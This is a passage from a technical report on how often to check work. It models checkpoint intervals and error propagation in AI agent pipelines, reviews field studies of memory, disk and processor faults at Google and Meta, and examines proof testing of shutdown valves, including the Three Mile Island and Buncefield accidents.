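Lengthening the interval no longer reduces the work of checking, because every step has to be inspected anyway. It only increases the amount of repeated work, so the best interval is a single step. If v is 0.2, a check of 20 steps takes 4 units of work, as before, and the total when checking every 20 steps is still 293 units. The total when checking every step is now 242 units instead of 1,010.

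Many real checks probably involve some fixed work as well as work proportional to the number of steps. For example, an auditor may need time to understand the task before reading any of the steps. Zhao and colleagues show that, when a check takes a fixed amount of work f plus v per step, the formula for the best interval still applies with f/(1 + v) in place of c. With f = 2 and v = 0.1, a check of 20 steps again takes 4 units of work, but the best interval falls from 18 steps to about 13. To choose an interval, an operator therefore needs to know the size of each part as well as the total.

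### Errors that vary or repeat

The error probability can vary because some steps are harder than others. Zhao and colleagues show that the formula still gives limits on the expected cost if this probability stays within known bounds. In the example, if the probability is always between 0.005 and 0.02, whatever happened in earlier steps, checking every 20 steps has an expected cost between 265 and 359.

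These bounds must also hold after a rollback, which is a demanding condition. A stray particle that flips a bit during one attempt is unlikely to flip the same bit during the next, but an agent that has misread an instruction may misread it again, particularly if the rollback also removed its memory of the failed attempt. If the agent gets a certain step wrong every time, it repeats the segment forever, whatever the choice of k. In tests on a language model, described in a later section, Zhao and colleagues found that error rates differed sharply between points in a chain.

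The operator can reduce such repetition by changing something before the next attempt, for example by telling the agent what the check found. The formula does not cover this, because the probability of success then changes with each attempt.

### Checks that miss errors

Suppose each check examines only the steps since the previous check and has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a faulty segment. An error that gets through then stays in the final result. With a check every 20 steps, about 20 per cent of the 200-step runs end with an undetected error. The average cost falls slightly, from 293 to 287, because accepting a faulty segment saves the work of repeating it, so an operator who looked only at cost would think the weaker check was better.

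Checking more often barely reduces the number of wrong results. Even with a check after every step, 18 per cent of runs end with an undetected error, because the agent makes about two errors in 200 steps and the checks miss roughly a tenth of them at any interval. Testing a valve more often helps because a later test can catch a fault that earlier tests missed by chance. The agent's later checks can also catch earlier misses if they examine the whole state instead of only the latest segment. But the last checkpoint may then already contain the error, so the agent needs older ones to return to.

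Repeating the check on the same segment also reduces random misses, but it doesn't help with errors that the check misses every time. Such errors may arise if the model that checks the work shares a misunderstanding with the model that did it.

Checks can also reject correct work, and repeating them makes this more common. Zhao and colleagues show that light, fallible checks after each step work well with occasional reliable ones. In their example, 5 per cent of steps go wrong. A light check takes as much effort as 0.2 of a step, accepts 1 per cent of wrong steps and rejects 5 per cent of right ones, while a perfect check of a whole segment takes as much effort as 2 steps. Using only the perfect check, about every five steps, brings the total effort to 1.81 steps per step of the task. Two light checks per step and no perfect check bring it to 1.63 and leave a small risk of error. One light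 check per step and a perfect check every 51 steps bring it to 1.41, and the final result is always correct.

### When the agent never goes back

Some systems pass work forward without ever returning to a checkpoint. One agent writes a plan, another turns it into code, a third documents the code, and each takes over the errors of the one before unless a check intercepts them. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model such a chain. Each step introduces a new error with probability g. If the step receives corrupted input, a check catches the corruption with probability ρ and stops it from spreading. The output is corrupted if the step makes a new error or if it passes on an old one. If m is the probability of corruption before the step, the probability afterwards is

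g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ)m

After many steps this stops changing. Setting it equal to m and solving gives the long-run probability of corruption:

m = g/(g + ρ − gρ)

If each step has a 1 per cent chance of introducing an error, the results are:

| Share of inherited errors that checks catch | Long-run share of corrupted work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 16.8% |
| 10% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 1.0% |

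Without checks, every chain eventually becomes corrupted, however rare new errors are. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of introducing an error, half of all chains are corrupted after 69 steps and 87 per cent after 200. Even weak checks keep the corrupted share from climbing towards 100 per cent. Perfect checks still leave 1 per cent of chains corrupted, because in this model a check examines only what a step receives and so misses any error made in the latest step.

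The formula can also describe occasional checks. Perfect checks made at random, on average once in 20 steps, catch an average of 5 per cent of inherited errors at each step and leave 16.8 per cent of the work corrupted. If the checks come at exactly every twentieth step, the corrupted share averages 9.9 per cent over time. Regular checks do better because they avoid long gaps, as regular inspections of a machine do.

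Anand and Singh present their work as analysis of a model, not as evidence about real agents. They simulated 72 combinations of g and ρ, each with 200,000 units of work, and the share of corrupted work never differed from the formula's prediction by more than 0.3 percentage points. However, the simulation used the same equation as the formula and started from the predicted answer, so it could reveal a mistake in the algebra or the program but not a false assumption. The model also assumes that work is either right or wrong and that errors are independent. Agents that run on the same language model may well make the same mistakes, so a check by one of them could catch fewer errors than the formula implies.

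### Actions that rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores only what the checkpoint contains. Aupy and colleagues assume that each checkpoint is a consistent record from which the whole application can resume, which is reasonable for a simulation that runs inside one machine. An agent's work often extends to websites, other people's mailboxes and shared files, which its checkpoints do not cover.

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) gives the example of a computer-use agent deleting a file, which may be difficult or impossible to reverse. A separate backup might restore the file, but other actions cannot be undone that way. Zhou and colleagues gave agents tasks that included booking hotels and flights and emailing a spreadsheet to a reimbursement office. An airline may refuse to cancel a booking, and the office may already have paid a claim by the time someone finds a mistake in the spreadsheet.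 Payments, published posts and disclosures of private information are similarly hard to reverse.

The formula fails for such actions partly because it counts the extra steps as the only harm from repeating a segment. With checks every 20 steps in the example, the agent performs each segment 1.22 times on average. If each segment includes one email, the agent sends 122 emails for every 100 that the task requires, and some of the extra emails are wrong.

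The formula also measures harm by the amount of work to redo. But a payment to the wrong account does its harm at once, and the size of that harm does not depend on the number of steps since the last check. If the money has gone, a check two steps later is hardly better than one 20 steps later.

An irreversible action therefore needs a check immediately before it, whatever the regular interval is. If the last check was ten steps ago and ε is 0.01, there is a 9.6 per cent chance that the agent is already working from an error. A perfect check that takes as long as 4 steps is then worthwhile if a wrong action would do more harm than losing about 42 steps of work. The agent can also prepare several irreversible actions, such as emails saved as drafts, and carry them out together after one check. If that check misses one error in ten, a tenth of the faulty drafts still go out and can't be recalled,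 even if a later check finds the errors.

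## Field records of memory, disks and processors

In logs from large groups of computers, most memory errors come from a small number of damaged parts, which keep producing errors after every scrub. These errors violate the scrubbing model's assumptions that errors strike memory words independently and that writing back the corrected value removes them.

### Memory errors from a few bad modules

Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber (2009), in *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, studied most of the machines in Google's fleet from January 2006 to June 2008. Each year, about a third of the machines and just over 8 per cent of the memory modules (the removable boards that carry the chips) had at least one memory error that the hardware corrected. The average was nearly 4,000 corrected errors per module per year, but the worst fifth of the modules with errors produced more than 94 per cent of the total. If errors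 had occurred independently and at the same rate on every module, practically all modules would have had some.

A memory module that had a corrected error was 13 to 228 times as likely as an error-free module to have a corrected error later that month. Stray particles don't produce this pattern, so Schroeder and colleagues conclude that lasting defects probably cause most of the errors. Busy machines also had more errors, even where a scrubber read the idle parts of memory. This suggests that heavy use triggers the defects and doesn't just reveal existing errors.

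The accumulation model also predicts far too few uncorrectable errors. If 4,000 errors a year fell at random on a 2-gigabyte module and a scrubber cleared them every 12 hours, about the time Google's scrubbers needed for 16 gigabytes, two errors would meet in one word about once in 25,000 years. On the platforms with scrubbers, where the code could correct only one wrong bit per word, a module had an uncorrectable error about once in 250 to 400 years. Part of the gap arises because a few modules have most of the errors. The rest is probably due to defects that damage several bits of a word at once, which scrubbing cannot prevent.

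These data cannot show how much the scrubbers helped, because the platforms with scrubbers were also the ones with the weaker error-correcting code. Those platforms had several times as many uncorrectable errors as the others.

### Why faster scrubbing does little for permanent faults

Sridharan and Liberty (2012), in *A Study of DRAM Failures in the Field*, used a scrubber to distinguish flipped bits from damaged chips in 11 months of logs from Jaguar, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 18,688 nodes and about 2.7 million memory chips. The scrubber rewrote every word every few hours, so a bit flipped by a particle would be correct again after one pass. About 71 per cent of the faulty chips still produced errors in later passes, which meant they were almost certainly damaged. The true share of permanent faults may be higher, because some damaged chips may have produced errors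 during only one pass.

Jaguar logged about 250,000 corrected errors a month, but a new fault arose only about every six hours, or 120 times a month. An operator who treated every logged error as a new fault would overestimate the error rate λ by a factor of about 2,000. Since the best scrub interval in the accumulation model is proportional to 1/λ, the chosen interval would be too short by the same factor. Error counts are also a poor guide to trends. Between the fourth and fifth months, the number of errors rose by 54 per cent, but the number of faults producing them rose by only 11 per cent.

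Scrubbing does not repair a stuck bit, so a second error can occur in the same word until somebody replaces the module. If a scrub takes 12 hours and replacement takes another 30 days, a new stuck bit remains in service for 30.25 days on average. Scrubbing twice as fast reduces this to 30.125 days, whereas replacing the module after 15 days reduces it to 15.25 days.

Only half of Jaguar's faults were confined to a single bit. Many of the others affected a row, a column or a whole bank, which is one of a chip's eight sections. Large faults are more dangerous because a later error is more likely to fall in a word that is already damaged. A node with a single-bit fault was 17 times as likely to have an uncorrected error as a fault-free node, and a node with a fault in wiring shared by several chips was 700 times as likely. Sridharan and Liberty therefore advise operators to replace modules with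 shared-wiring faults first.

Jaguar also had a stronger code, known as chipkill, which can correct any number of wrong bits in a word if they all come from the same chip. Sridharan and Liberty identified the logged errors that an ordinary code, which corrects one bit per word, could not have corrected. They calculated that chipkill had reduced the rate of uncorrected errors 42-fold. They assumed that operators replace a module after its first uncorrected error, which was the practice on Jaguar. Faster scrubbing could not have had the same effect, because the bits of a failed chip can all go wrong at once.

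### Repeat errors and what to do about them

Hwang, Stefanovici and Schroeder (2012), in *Cosmic Rays Don't Strike Twice*, found similar patterns in a more varied set of machines. They combined logs from two IBM Blue Gene supercomputers, a Canadian computing cluster and 20,000 Google machines chosen at random from those with memory errors. The logs covered five to nineteen months and nearly 300 terabyte-years (the amount of memory multiplied by the time observed). The study by Li and colleagues, whose curve of falling fault rates appeared earlier, included only 12 machines with errors.

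Between 65 and 82 per cent of the memory banks with errors showed a pattern typical of permanent damage, such as repeated errors at one address. Ninety per cent of the repeats came within two weeks.

Some of the Google machines had a scrubber that read all of memory at least once a day. Hwang and colleagues expected it to reveal repeat errors sooner, but it made little difference, even for errors that took several days to recur. Their explanation is that many defects are intermittent and produce errors only under certain patterns of use, which a scrubber that reads memory in order may never reproduce. The finding applies only to repeat errors. A scrubber may still be the quickest way to find a flipped bit in memory that no program is using.

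Field records give mixed evidence on whether operating systems should retire, or stop using, damaged pages, the small blocks into which they divide memory. On the Blue Gene machines, a tenth of the pages with errors accounted for more than 90 per cent of the errors, so Hwang and colleagues consider retiring them promising. Sridharan and Liberty calculated that retiring up to 6.25 per cent of a node's memory would have prevented only 8 per cent of Jaguar's uncorrected errors. Both findings can be right because retiring pages prevents repeated errors from small faults, but chipkill could already correct most of those on Jaguar, and the errors it could not correct came disproportionately from large faults.

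At Google, 65 to 80 per cent of uncorrectable errors followed a corrected one within the same month, but only 0.1 to 2.3 per cent of modules with a corrected error went on to have an uncorrectable one that month. An operator who replaced every module after its first corrected error would therefore have to replace between 43 and 1,000 modules to prevent one uncorrectable error. Schroeder and colleagues think this is worthwhile only where downtime is very expensive.

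The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Corrected errors in Google's modules became more frequent after 10 to 18 months of use and then levelled off, while new faults on Jaguar became slightly rarer during its second year. The trends may not conflict, because one study counts errors and the other counts faults, but neither provides a λ that an operator could use for the whole life of a module.

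All of these machines are now old, and Sridharan and Liberty warn that the pattern of faults depends on the internal design of the chips. AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run large models, use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips close to the processor. Meta (2025) attributes more than 66 per cent of the interruptions in training its Llama 3 language models to failures of components that include this memory, processors and network switches. Because the figure combines these failures, it gives little indication of how often such memory needs scrubbing.

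### Disks that return the wrong data

Disk drives contain hundreds of thousands of lines of their own code, and a bug in that code can corrupt data without making a sector unreadable. For example, if the drive writes a block to the wrong address, both that address and the intended one may still read normally. A scrub that only checks whether each sector is readable will never find the error. To find it, the storage system has to compare the data with a checksum kept elsewhere or with the parity on other disks.

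### Processors that compute wrongly

Much of a processor's circuitry has no error-detecting code. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) described "mercurial cores" at Google, individual processor cores that sometimes compute wrong results without warning, and reported a few per several thousand machines. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) put the rate of silent data corruption at Meta at about one in 1,000 devices, whereas earlier models based on stray particles had assumed one in a million.

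A processor at Meta calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24, which caused rows to go missing from a database. The same processor may get almost every other calculation right, because these defects often depend on the exact numbers, as well as on voltage and temperature. They can also develop with age. Dixit and colleagues ran the same sequence of computations on a device every day, and it gave correct answers for six months before it failed.

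Testing such a processor is different from scrubbing a memory. The test is designed to make the defect produce an error. If an error appears, the operator can remove the processor, but the wrong results from earlier work remain wherever programs have stored them, and the test does not identify them.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, give more recent figures for Google. They estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that the makers' tests missed, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. The silent-corruption figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 platforms, with no clear improvement in newer generations. In tests of known bad processors on two of the platforms, the median rate was about one wrong output per 51 days of continuous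 running.

They also recorded how Google found the defective machines on one widely used platform:

| How Google found the defect | Share of defective machines | Machines per million |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before the machine entered service | 12% | 479 |
| Tests during service, in spare time or with the machine taken offline | 29% | 1,099 |
| Crashes and other suspicious events | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks built into important programs | 10% | 393 |

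Deliberate tests found only 41 per cent. Each row of the table includes only machines that the methods above it had missed, so the table does not rank the methods by strength. It does show that a large share of detections came from symptoms, although the lower rows omit any defect that never causes a crash or triggers a program's own checks.

Repeated crashes on the same core are a useful symptom of silent corruption. Google suspects a core if, within 30 days, it has at least five crashes of the operating system's kernel, in at least three different places in the code, and accounts for at least 80 per cent of the machine's kernel crashes. A software bug would usually cause crashes in the same place in the code on many cores. Further tests confirmed silent corruption in more than 70 per cent of the cores this rule flagged, and Mitra and colleagues count fewer than 10 per cent as false alarms.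 The rest were uncertain.

### Meta's two testing schemes

Meta's experience is the clearest practical example of the choice between thorough and frequent checks. Dixit and colleagues compared two testing schemes over about three years. Fleetscanner tests machines that are out of service for maintenance, such as a software upgrade or a repair. Its tests can run for minutes and use the whole machine. Ripple runs much shorter tests on machines doing production work, and Meta adjusts the tests to each workload to slow it as little as possible.

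| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 68 million in total | 2.5 billion a month |
| Total testing time | 4 billion seconds | 100 million seconds a month |
| Average length of a test | About a minute | About 0.04 seconds |
| Share of all detected defects that it can find | 93% | 77% |
| Share that the other scheme cannot find | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both can find | 5 to 6 months | 15 days |

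The average lengths are calculated from the totals. If Fleetscanner's 4 billion seconds were spread evenly over three years, they would come to about 110 million a month, so the schemes use similar amounts of testing time. Fleetscanner also makes maintenance longer, but it avoids most of the overhead of emptying a machine of work by waiting until Meta has to do that anyway. Meta (2022) reports an average wait of 180 days.

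Each scheme misses some defects. Some show up only in long, intensive tests, which would disrupt production work. Others appear when a core switches rapidly between a test and ordinary work, so Fleetscanner misses them however long it runs.

A rough calculation shows how interval and coverage combine. Suppose that new defects arise at a steady rate, that Fleetscanner reaches each machine every 180 days and Ripple every 15, and that each always finds the defects within its coverage. Suppose also that a defect outside the coverage stays in service for two years, until Meta replaces the machine. For Ripple alone, 77 per cent of defects last 7.5 days on average and 23 per cent last 730 days, which gives a mean of 174 days. The same method gives these figures for other arrangements:

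| Arrangement | Average time a defect stays in service |
|---|---|
| Ripple every 15 days | 174 days |
| Ripple every 7.5 days | 171 days |
| Fleetscanner every 180 days | 135 days |
| Both, at 15 and 180 days | 26 days |
| Both, at 15 and 52 days | 12 days |

Doubling the frequency of Ripple shortens the average by only three days, because nearly all of the average comes from defects that Ripple cannot find. Adding Fleetscanner shortens it by 148 days. If Meta could use only one scheme, Ripple would be better if a missed defect remained in service for less than about 16 months, and Fleetscanner if it remained longer.

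The last row is close to Meta's current practice, since Meta now reports that Fleetscanner covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Once another scheme deals quickly with most defects, running the thorough test more often helps more than speeding up the quick one. However, the percentages come from only one family of processor defects, and Dixit and colleagues found that the split between the schemes varies with the type of defect.

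Meta has since added Hardware Sentinel, which looks for patterns in the errors that programs raise during ordinary work and needs no testing time. Meta claims that the tool outperforms testing-based methods by 41 per cent but does not explain the measure. The claim is at least consistent with Google's experience that crashes and other suspicious events revealed nearly half of its defective machines.

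### Silent errors in AI training

A large training run uses thousands of accelerators that exchange results at every step, so one faulty accelerator can spoil the work of all the others. Meta describes two common ways this happens. In one, a wrong calculation produces a value that is not a valid number, and invalid values spread through later calculations until the whole run halts. In the other, an accelerator miscalculates a gradient, the set of adjustments that a training step makes to the model, but the result looks plausible. Training appears to continue normally while the model fails to improve, and it can take weeks or months for anyone to notice.

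Returning to a checkpoint does not solve either problem while the faulty accelerator remains in use. The formulas for rollback assume that each retry has an independent chance of success, but a retry here runs on the same defective hardware. Meta's engineers therefore look for the faulty machine first, repeating a short piece of training on smaller and smaller groups of machines until they isolate the one that causes the error. With 1,024 machines, halving the group each time takes ten rounds, provided that the error recurs whenever the faulty machine takes part. Meta warns that the error often depends on the data, voltage and temperature, so a faulty machine may pass the test.

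Engineers can also save checkpoints much more often, which helps them identify the accelerator where an invalid value first appeared. This is less useful when a gradient is wrong but plausible, because nothing in the checkpoint marks it as wrong.

For errors of that kind, Meta describes repeating randomly chosen training steps on spare machines and comparing the results. Mitra and colleagues also favour checking only a sample of the work. They argue that a defective chip will keep making errors, so sampling should eventually catch it. They added checks covering 1 per cent of the running time to thousands of training runs at Google. At the median, known defective accelerators produced about one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checking.

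At that rate, sampling finds bad chips slowly. In a cluster of 10,000 accelerators where one in 1,000 is defective, the ten bad chips together produce a wrong output every four and a half days, but checking 1 per cent of the work catches one of these errors only about every 15 months. This estimate assumes that every bad chip produces errors at the typical rate, and a few much worse ones would be caught sooner. Even so, sampling at this level can remove bad chips from a fleet over the years but cannot protect a training run that lasts a few months.

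### Defects that no test has found

Fleetscanner's 93 per cent is a share of the defects that Meta has detected, and the number it has not detected is unknown. One way to estimate it is the method biologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Of every 100 detected defects, Fleetscanner found 93 and Ripple found 77. Fleetscanner also found 70 of Ripple's 77, or 91 per cent. If it finds the same share of the defects that Ripple misses, its 93 imply a total of about 102, or about two undetected defects for every 100 detected.

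This estimate is probably too low. It assumes that the two schemes miss defects independently, but Ripple's tests are adapted from Fleetscanner's and may miss the same ones. Mitra and colleagues describe several occasions when Google's tests found fewer and fewer defects and so appeared to have found nearly all of them, but further tests then found many more. A falling number of detections can therefore mean that a test has already found the defects it is able to detect.

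The effect of a different interval is equally hard to determine from these records. Fleetscanner tests some machines much more often than others, but comparing them directly would be misleading because machines that often go in for repair are more likely to be faulty in the first place. Meta's move from a 180-day interval to one of 45 to 60 days might have provided better evidence, but its 2025 account does not compare detection delays before and after. To measure the effect of the interval, an operator would have to randomly assign different intervals to similar machines, then give them all the same thorough test at the end.

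## Test records and accident investigations of safety equipment

Records of proof tests, like Google's and Meta's records of faulty processors, include a failure only if a test could reveal it or the equipment failed in use. For emergency shutdown valves, this limitation affects leaks most. A valve that closes on command but still lets gas through has failed dangerously, yet it passes any test that only checks whether it moved.

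### What tests found in 387 valves

*An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes* (Kriescher, 2025) analysed maintenance and test records for 387 emergency shutdown valves with a combined 54 million hours of operation. Companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive, so the records were hard to get. Four organisations supplied records, but only two had data suitable for analysis. The valves included riser valves on offshore platforms, valves that protect processing plants, and valves that close when pipeline pressure rises too high.

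In all three groups, the most common dangerous failure was failure to close, followed by closing too slowly and leaking when closed. For the processing plants, the shares were 71, 16 and 13 per cent. Kriescher found the same order in OREDA, a collection of reliability data from the oil and gas industry, and in the British regulator's records of riser valve failures from 2006 to 2014.

Kriescher estimated the coverage of a full-stroke test by adding the first two shares, assuming that a technician who closes the valve completely and times the movement should notice if it sticks or moves slowly. This gives a coverage of between 81 and 87 per cent of dangerous failures, depending on the group. Rausand and Lundteigen's division of failures implied a limit of 80 per cent for a similar test. Published estimates vary so widely that, according to Kriescher, the choice among them can change PFDavg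 almost tenfold.

The figure of 81 to 87 per cent is a share of recorded failures, and the records may omit many leaks because most of the companies did not test for leakage. Suppose a company records 100 dangerous failures, of which 85 are valves that stuck or moved slowly and 15 are leaks, so coverage appears to be 85 per cent. If the company missed two-thirds of the leaks, there were 45 leaks among 130 failures, and coverage was 65 per cent. With recorded failures at 0.000001 per hour, yearly tests and an overhaul every ten years, including the 30 missing leaks would raise PFDavg from 0.010 to 0.023. Agreement with other databases provides little reassurance, since they may rely on similar tests.

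An added leakage test can still miss leaks that would occur in operation. Kriescher notes that technicians usually do such tests with the plant shut down, at pressures far below those in operation, and a seal that holds at low pressure may leak at high pressure. Technicians also partly infer that a valve has closed from a position indicator or a limit switch, which does not prove that the ball inside the valve has turned all the way.

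Partial-stroke tests can reveal a valve stuck fully open but not one that stops halfway. In the records for the two groups with detailed descriptions, about 70 per cent of the valves that failed to close were stuck open. Rausand and Lundteigen had assumed 80 per cent. Using 70 per cent in their calculation lowers the estimated coverage of a partial stroke from 65 to 61 per cent, before any allowance for faulty test equipment.

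### How long an interval the records support

The pipeline valves show that records of this size can determine a test interval only roughly. Over nine years, 130 valves had 27 dangerous failures, which gives a λ of 0.0000026 per hour. With perfect tests and a PFDavg ceiling of 0.01, the longest permitted interval would be about ten and a half months. But because there were only 27 failures, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0000018 to 0.0000036 per hour, which puts the longest permitted test interval anywhere between just under eight months and 15 months.

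Kriescher nevertheless concludes that operators could double the usual intervals, from six months to a year for partial strokes and from one year to two for full strokes. This conclusion comes from a fuzzy inference system, not from a comparison of valves tested at different intervals. The system is a set of rules that turns loose categories such as "low" and "very high" into numbers. Its inputs are each component's failure rate and the chance that a test reveals the failure, and its output approximates their product, the rate of failures that the test reveals.

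Kriescher validated the system mainly by comparing its results with experts' estimates, and found close agreement. This confirms that the rules reproduce the experts' arithmetic, but not that the experts were right about the valves. Estimates of coverage from the new method and the conventional one differed by up to 3 per cent for full strokes and up to 22 per cent for partial strokes.

Raising coverage from 84 to 87 per cent cannot by itself justify doubling the interval between full strokes. For a valve with a λ of 0.000001 per hour and an overhaul every ten years, the higher coverage lowers PFDavg by about 0.0012, but doubling the interval from one year to two then raises it by 0.0038. The longer interval may still be acceptable if the valve's PFDavg was already well below its limit, which an operator would need to establish for that valve.

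Operators can estimate λ from their own tests, and Green and Bell describe some precautions for doing so. In their example, 750 devices have 52 failures in ten years, only 14 of them dangerous. An operator who counted all 52 would overestimate the dangerous failure rate almost fourfold and, with a fixed ceiling on PFDavg, test almost four times as often as necessary.

Test records can easily understate λ if technicians repair a device before testing it. A sticking valve, for example, will pass if they clean and lubricate it first. Green and Bell therefore insist that technicians test a device as they find it. When a calibration reveals a faulty test instrument, they advise rechecking everything that staff have tested with it since it was last known to be good, because one bad pressure calibrator could have given a whole set of sensors the same hidden error.

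### Tests that cause trouble

The cost of testing encourages operators to test less often. Green and Bell give the example of a test that requires a plant to stop for eight hours. It costs £137,550, of which £136,000 is lost production. If staff could do the test without stopping production, it would cost about £1,550 and, by the square-root rule, the cheapest interval would be about a ninth as long.

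Green and Bell also point out that fewer tests mean fewer chances to introduce errors. In 1992 staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that most of the tests it required on running reactors were important, but that some could cause a sudden shutdown, wear out equipment or expose workers to radiation for too little benefit. In 1993 the Commission invited plants to apply to do some tests less often. Since 2009 it has also let plants move most test intervals into a programme of their own. A plant may then lengthen an interval if a risk assessment supports it, but must monitor the equipment's performance afterwards.

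Test data cannot easily show how often tests leave equipment disabled, because the next test usually starts by putting everything in position. Two accidents show how a test can leave equipment disabled.

### Closed valves at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost the main water supply to its steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, as intended. However, a closed valve on each of the two pipes between the pumps and the steam generators blocked the water.

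Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the pumps were running but missed the two lights that showed the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one of them. Nobody knows why the operator missed the other. About eight minutes passed before the staff discovered the problem and opened the valves.

The plant's licence required these valves to be open whenever the reactor was running. Staff had closed them two days earlier to test the emergency system. Investigators could not establish whether the staff had forgotten to reopen them or someone had closed them again later. The latent error therefore lasted two days at most. The test could not guarantee the position of the valves afterwards.

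If the test left the valves closed, more frequent tests would not have helped, because each one would have been another opportunity for the same mistake. A quick look at the valve positions would have been more useful, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that there was no systematic check of them when shifts changed. With eight-hour shifts, such a check would have happened about six times in two days.

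Checking valve positions between tests can greatly reduce the time a system spends disabled. Suppose that staff test a system monthly and leave a valve closed after one test in 100, which disables the system. If only the next test reveals the mistake, the system is out of action 1 per cent of the time. If someone checks the valve positions every eight hours and always notices a closed valve, it is out of action at most about 0.01 per cent of the time. The valve check does not need to show that the pumps work, so it is simple enough to repeat every shift.

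The main problem at Three Mile Island was a relief valve that stuck open and let the reactor's cooling water escape while the operators misunderstood what was happening. Closed valves also blocked emergency feedwater for eight minutes, which added to the confusion but probably made little difference to the damage. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island attributed the accident to a series of human, institutional and mechanical failures.

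The company's procedures required staff to close a second valve to isolate the relief valve if the temperature in the relief valve's discharge pipe exceeded 130°F (54°C). The temperature had been well above that, but staff had left the second valve open. A shift supervisor also testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. More frequent readings would have added little, because staff had not acted on the information they already had.

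### The disabled switch at Buncefield

Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, overflowed with petrol early on 11 December 2005. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour exploded. Over 40 people were injured, nobody died, and the fire lasted five days. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), the official account of the underlying causes, attributes the overflow to the failure of both a gauge that showed the fuel level and an independent switch that should have stopped the filling.

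The switch was at the top of the tank. When the tank was nearly full, its floating lid would lift a weight, which raised a magnet and triggered an alarm and an automatic shutdown. To test the switch without filling the tank, a technician raised a lever on the outside, which moved the magnet in the same way. The technician then had to return the lever to the horizontal and padlock it there.

The padlock was essential because the lever could also move below the horizontal. The manufacturer had included this position for switches that detect a low fuel level, but it had no use on a high-level switch and stopped it from working. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and they installed the switch without it. After the periodic tests, they left the lever unsecured, either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

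The missing padlock was a dormant fault that dated from the installation of the switch on 1 July 2004, more than 17 months before the explosion. The lowered lever was a latent error that may have been much more recent, because every test moved the lever. The site's schedule called for monthly tests of the alarm and a yearly test of the shutdown from one tank only. Investigators found no evidence of how these intervals were chosen.

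The monthly test checked the alarm circuit but not the state of the switch in normal use. If the lever had been down since the previous test, raising it during the test made the switch work again, so the switch would pass. A technician could have discovered the problem only by noticing the lever's position before touching it, which is why Green and Bell advise testing equipment as found.

Checking the lever between tests would have helped, and so would a padlock. Weekly tests would not have solved the problem, because each one could have left the lever down again, in the disabled position. The manufacturer later fitted a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal, so it can no longer reach that position.

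### The gauge that staff knew was unreliable

By contrast, the gauge on the same tank stuck at 03:05, while the tank was filling, and the displayed level stopped rising. The tank's three ordinary alarms depended on this reading, so none of them could sound. The tank overflowed at 05:37, just over two and a half hours after the gauge stuck.

Here, more frequent checks could have prevented the accident. A supervisor who compared the displayed level with the expected level every hour would have had at least two chances to notice the discrepancy. But the control room had one screen for this system, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of five. The supervisors relied on the alarms to know when a tank was nearly full. They also lacked direct information about the flow from two of the three pipelines, including the one filling Tank 912. Later versions of the gauging system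 could raise an alarm when the level did not change as it should during filling.

The gauge had already stuck 14 times since 31 August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes called the contractor. Freeing the gauge removed the error but left the fault that caused it. Supervisors did not record every incident, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. The COMAH Competent Authority counts the lack of an effective system for logging faults among the most important management failures behind the accident.

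Slow repairs can also outweigh the benefit of earlier detection. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 did not work, but they kept using the tank and did not replace the switch until 1 July. With monthly tests, a failure goes undetected for about 15 days on average. The wait of almost three months for a replacement brings the total to about 100 days. Testing every two weeks would reduce that by only about a week.

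According to *Buncefield 20 years on*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, reforms after the Buncefield accident set new benchmarks for overfill prevention, automatic shutdown and safety management.

### Telling the causes apart

A riser valve that corrodes during seven years without a test needs more frequent testing. Detecting a leak that nobody measures requires a different test, and detecting a lever left in the wrong position requires a check after the test. All three problems can produce the same average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), so an operator cannot choose the right remedy from that average alone.

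For example, suppose that three valves have yearly tests and an overhaul every ten years. Each valve is out of action 1 per cent of the time on average, but for a different reason:

| Cause of failure | Chance that the valve is out of action just after a test | Just before the next test | Average if tests become half-yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion that the test finds | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| A mistake after one test in 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
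| Leakage that the test cannot find | 0.2% after the first test, 1.8% after the ninth | 0.4% before the second test, 2% before the overhaul | 1% |

In principle, an operator can sort failures by time since the last test and time since the last overhaul to distinguish these patterns.

It is hard to get enough observations. If 1 per cent of tests leave a valve disabled, an operator would need about 300 observations soon after tests to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one disabled valve. Emergencies are far too rare to provide that many. Records of unplanned shutdowns can supply some, because the valves have to close then too. A second person could also inspect a random sample of equipment the day after its test, looking for closed valves, disconnected wires and misplaced levers. This would measure the rate of such mistakes directly, without stopping production or repeating the full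 test.

### What one accident can prove

The Buncefield accident showed that a switch can pass its test and be left unable to work, which disproves the assumption that a test always restores equipment to working order. This one accident does not show how often tests end this way, because there is no comparable investigation of the tests after which the switch's lever stayed horizontal.

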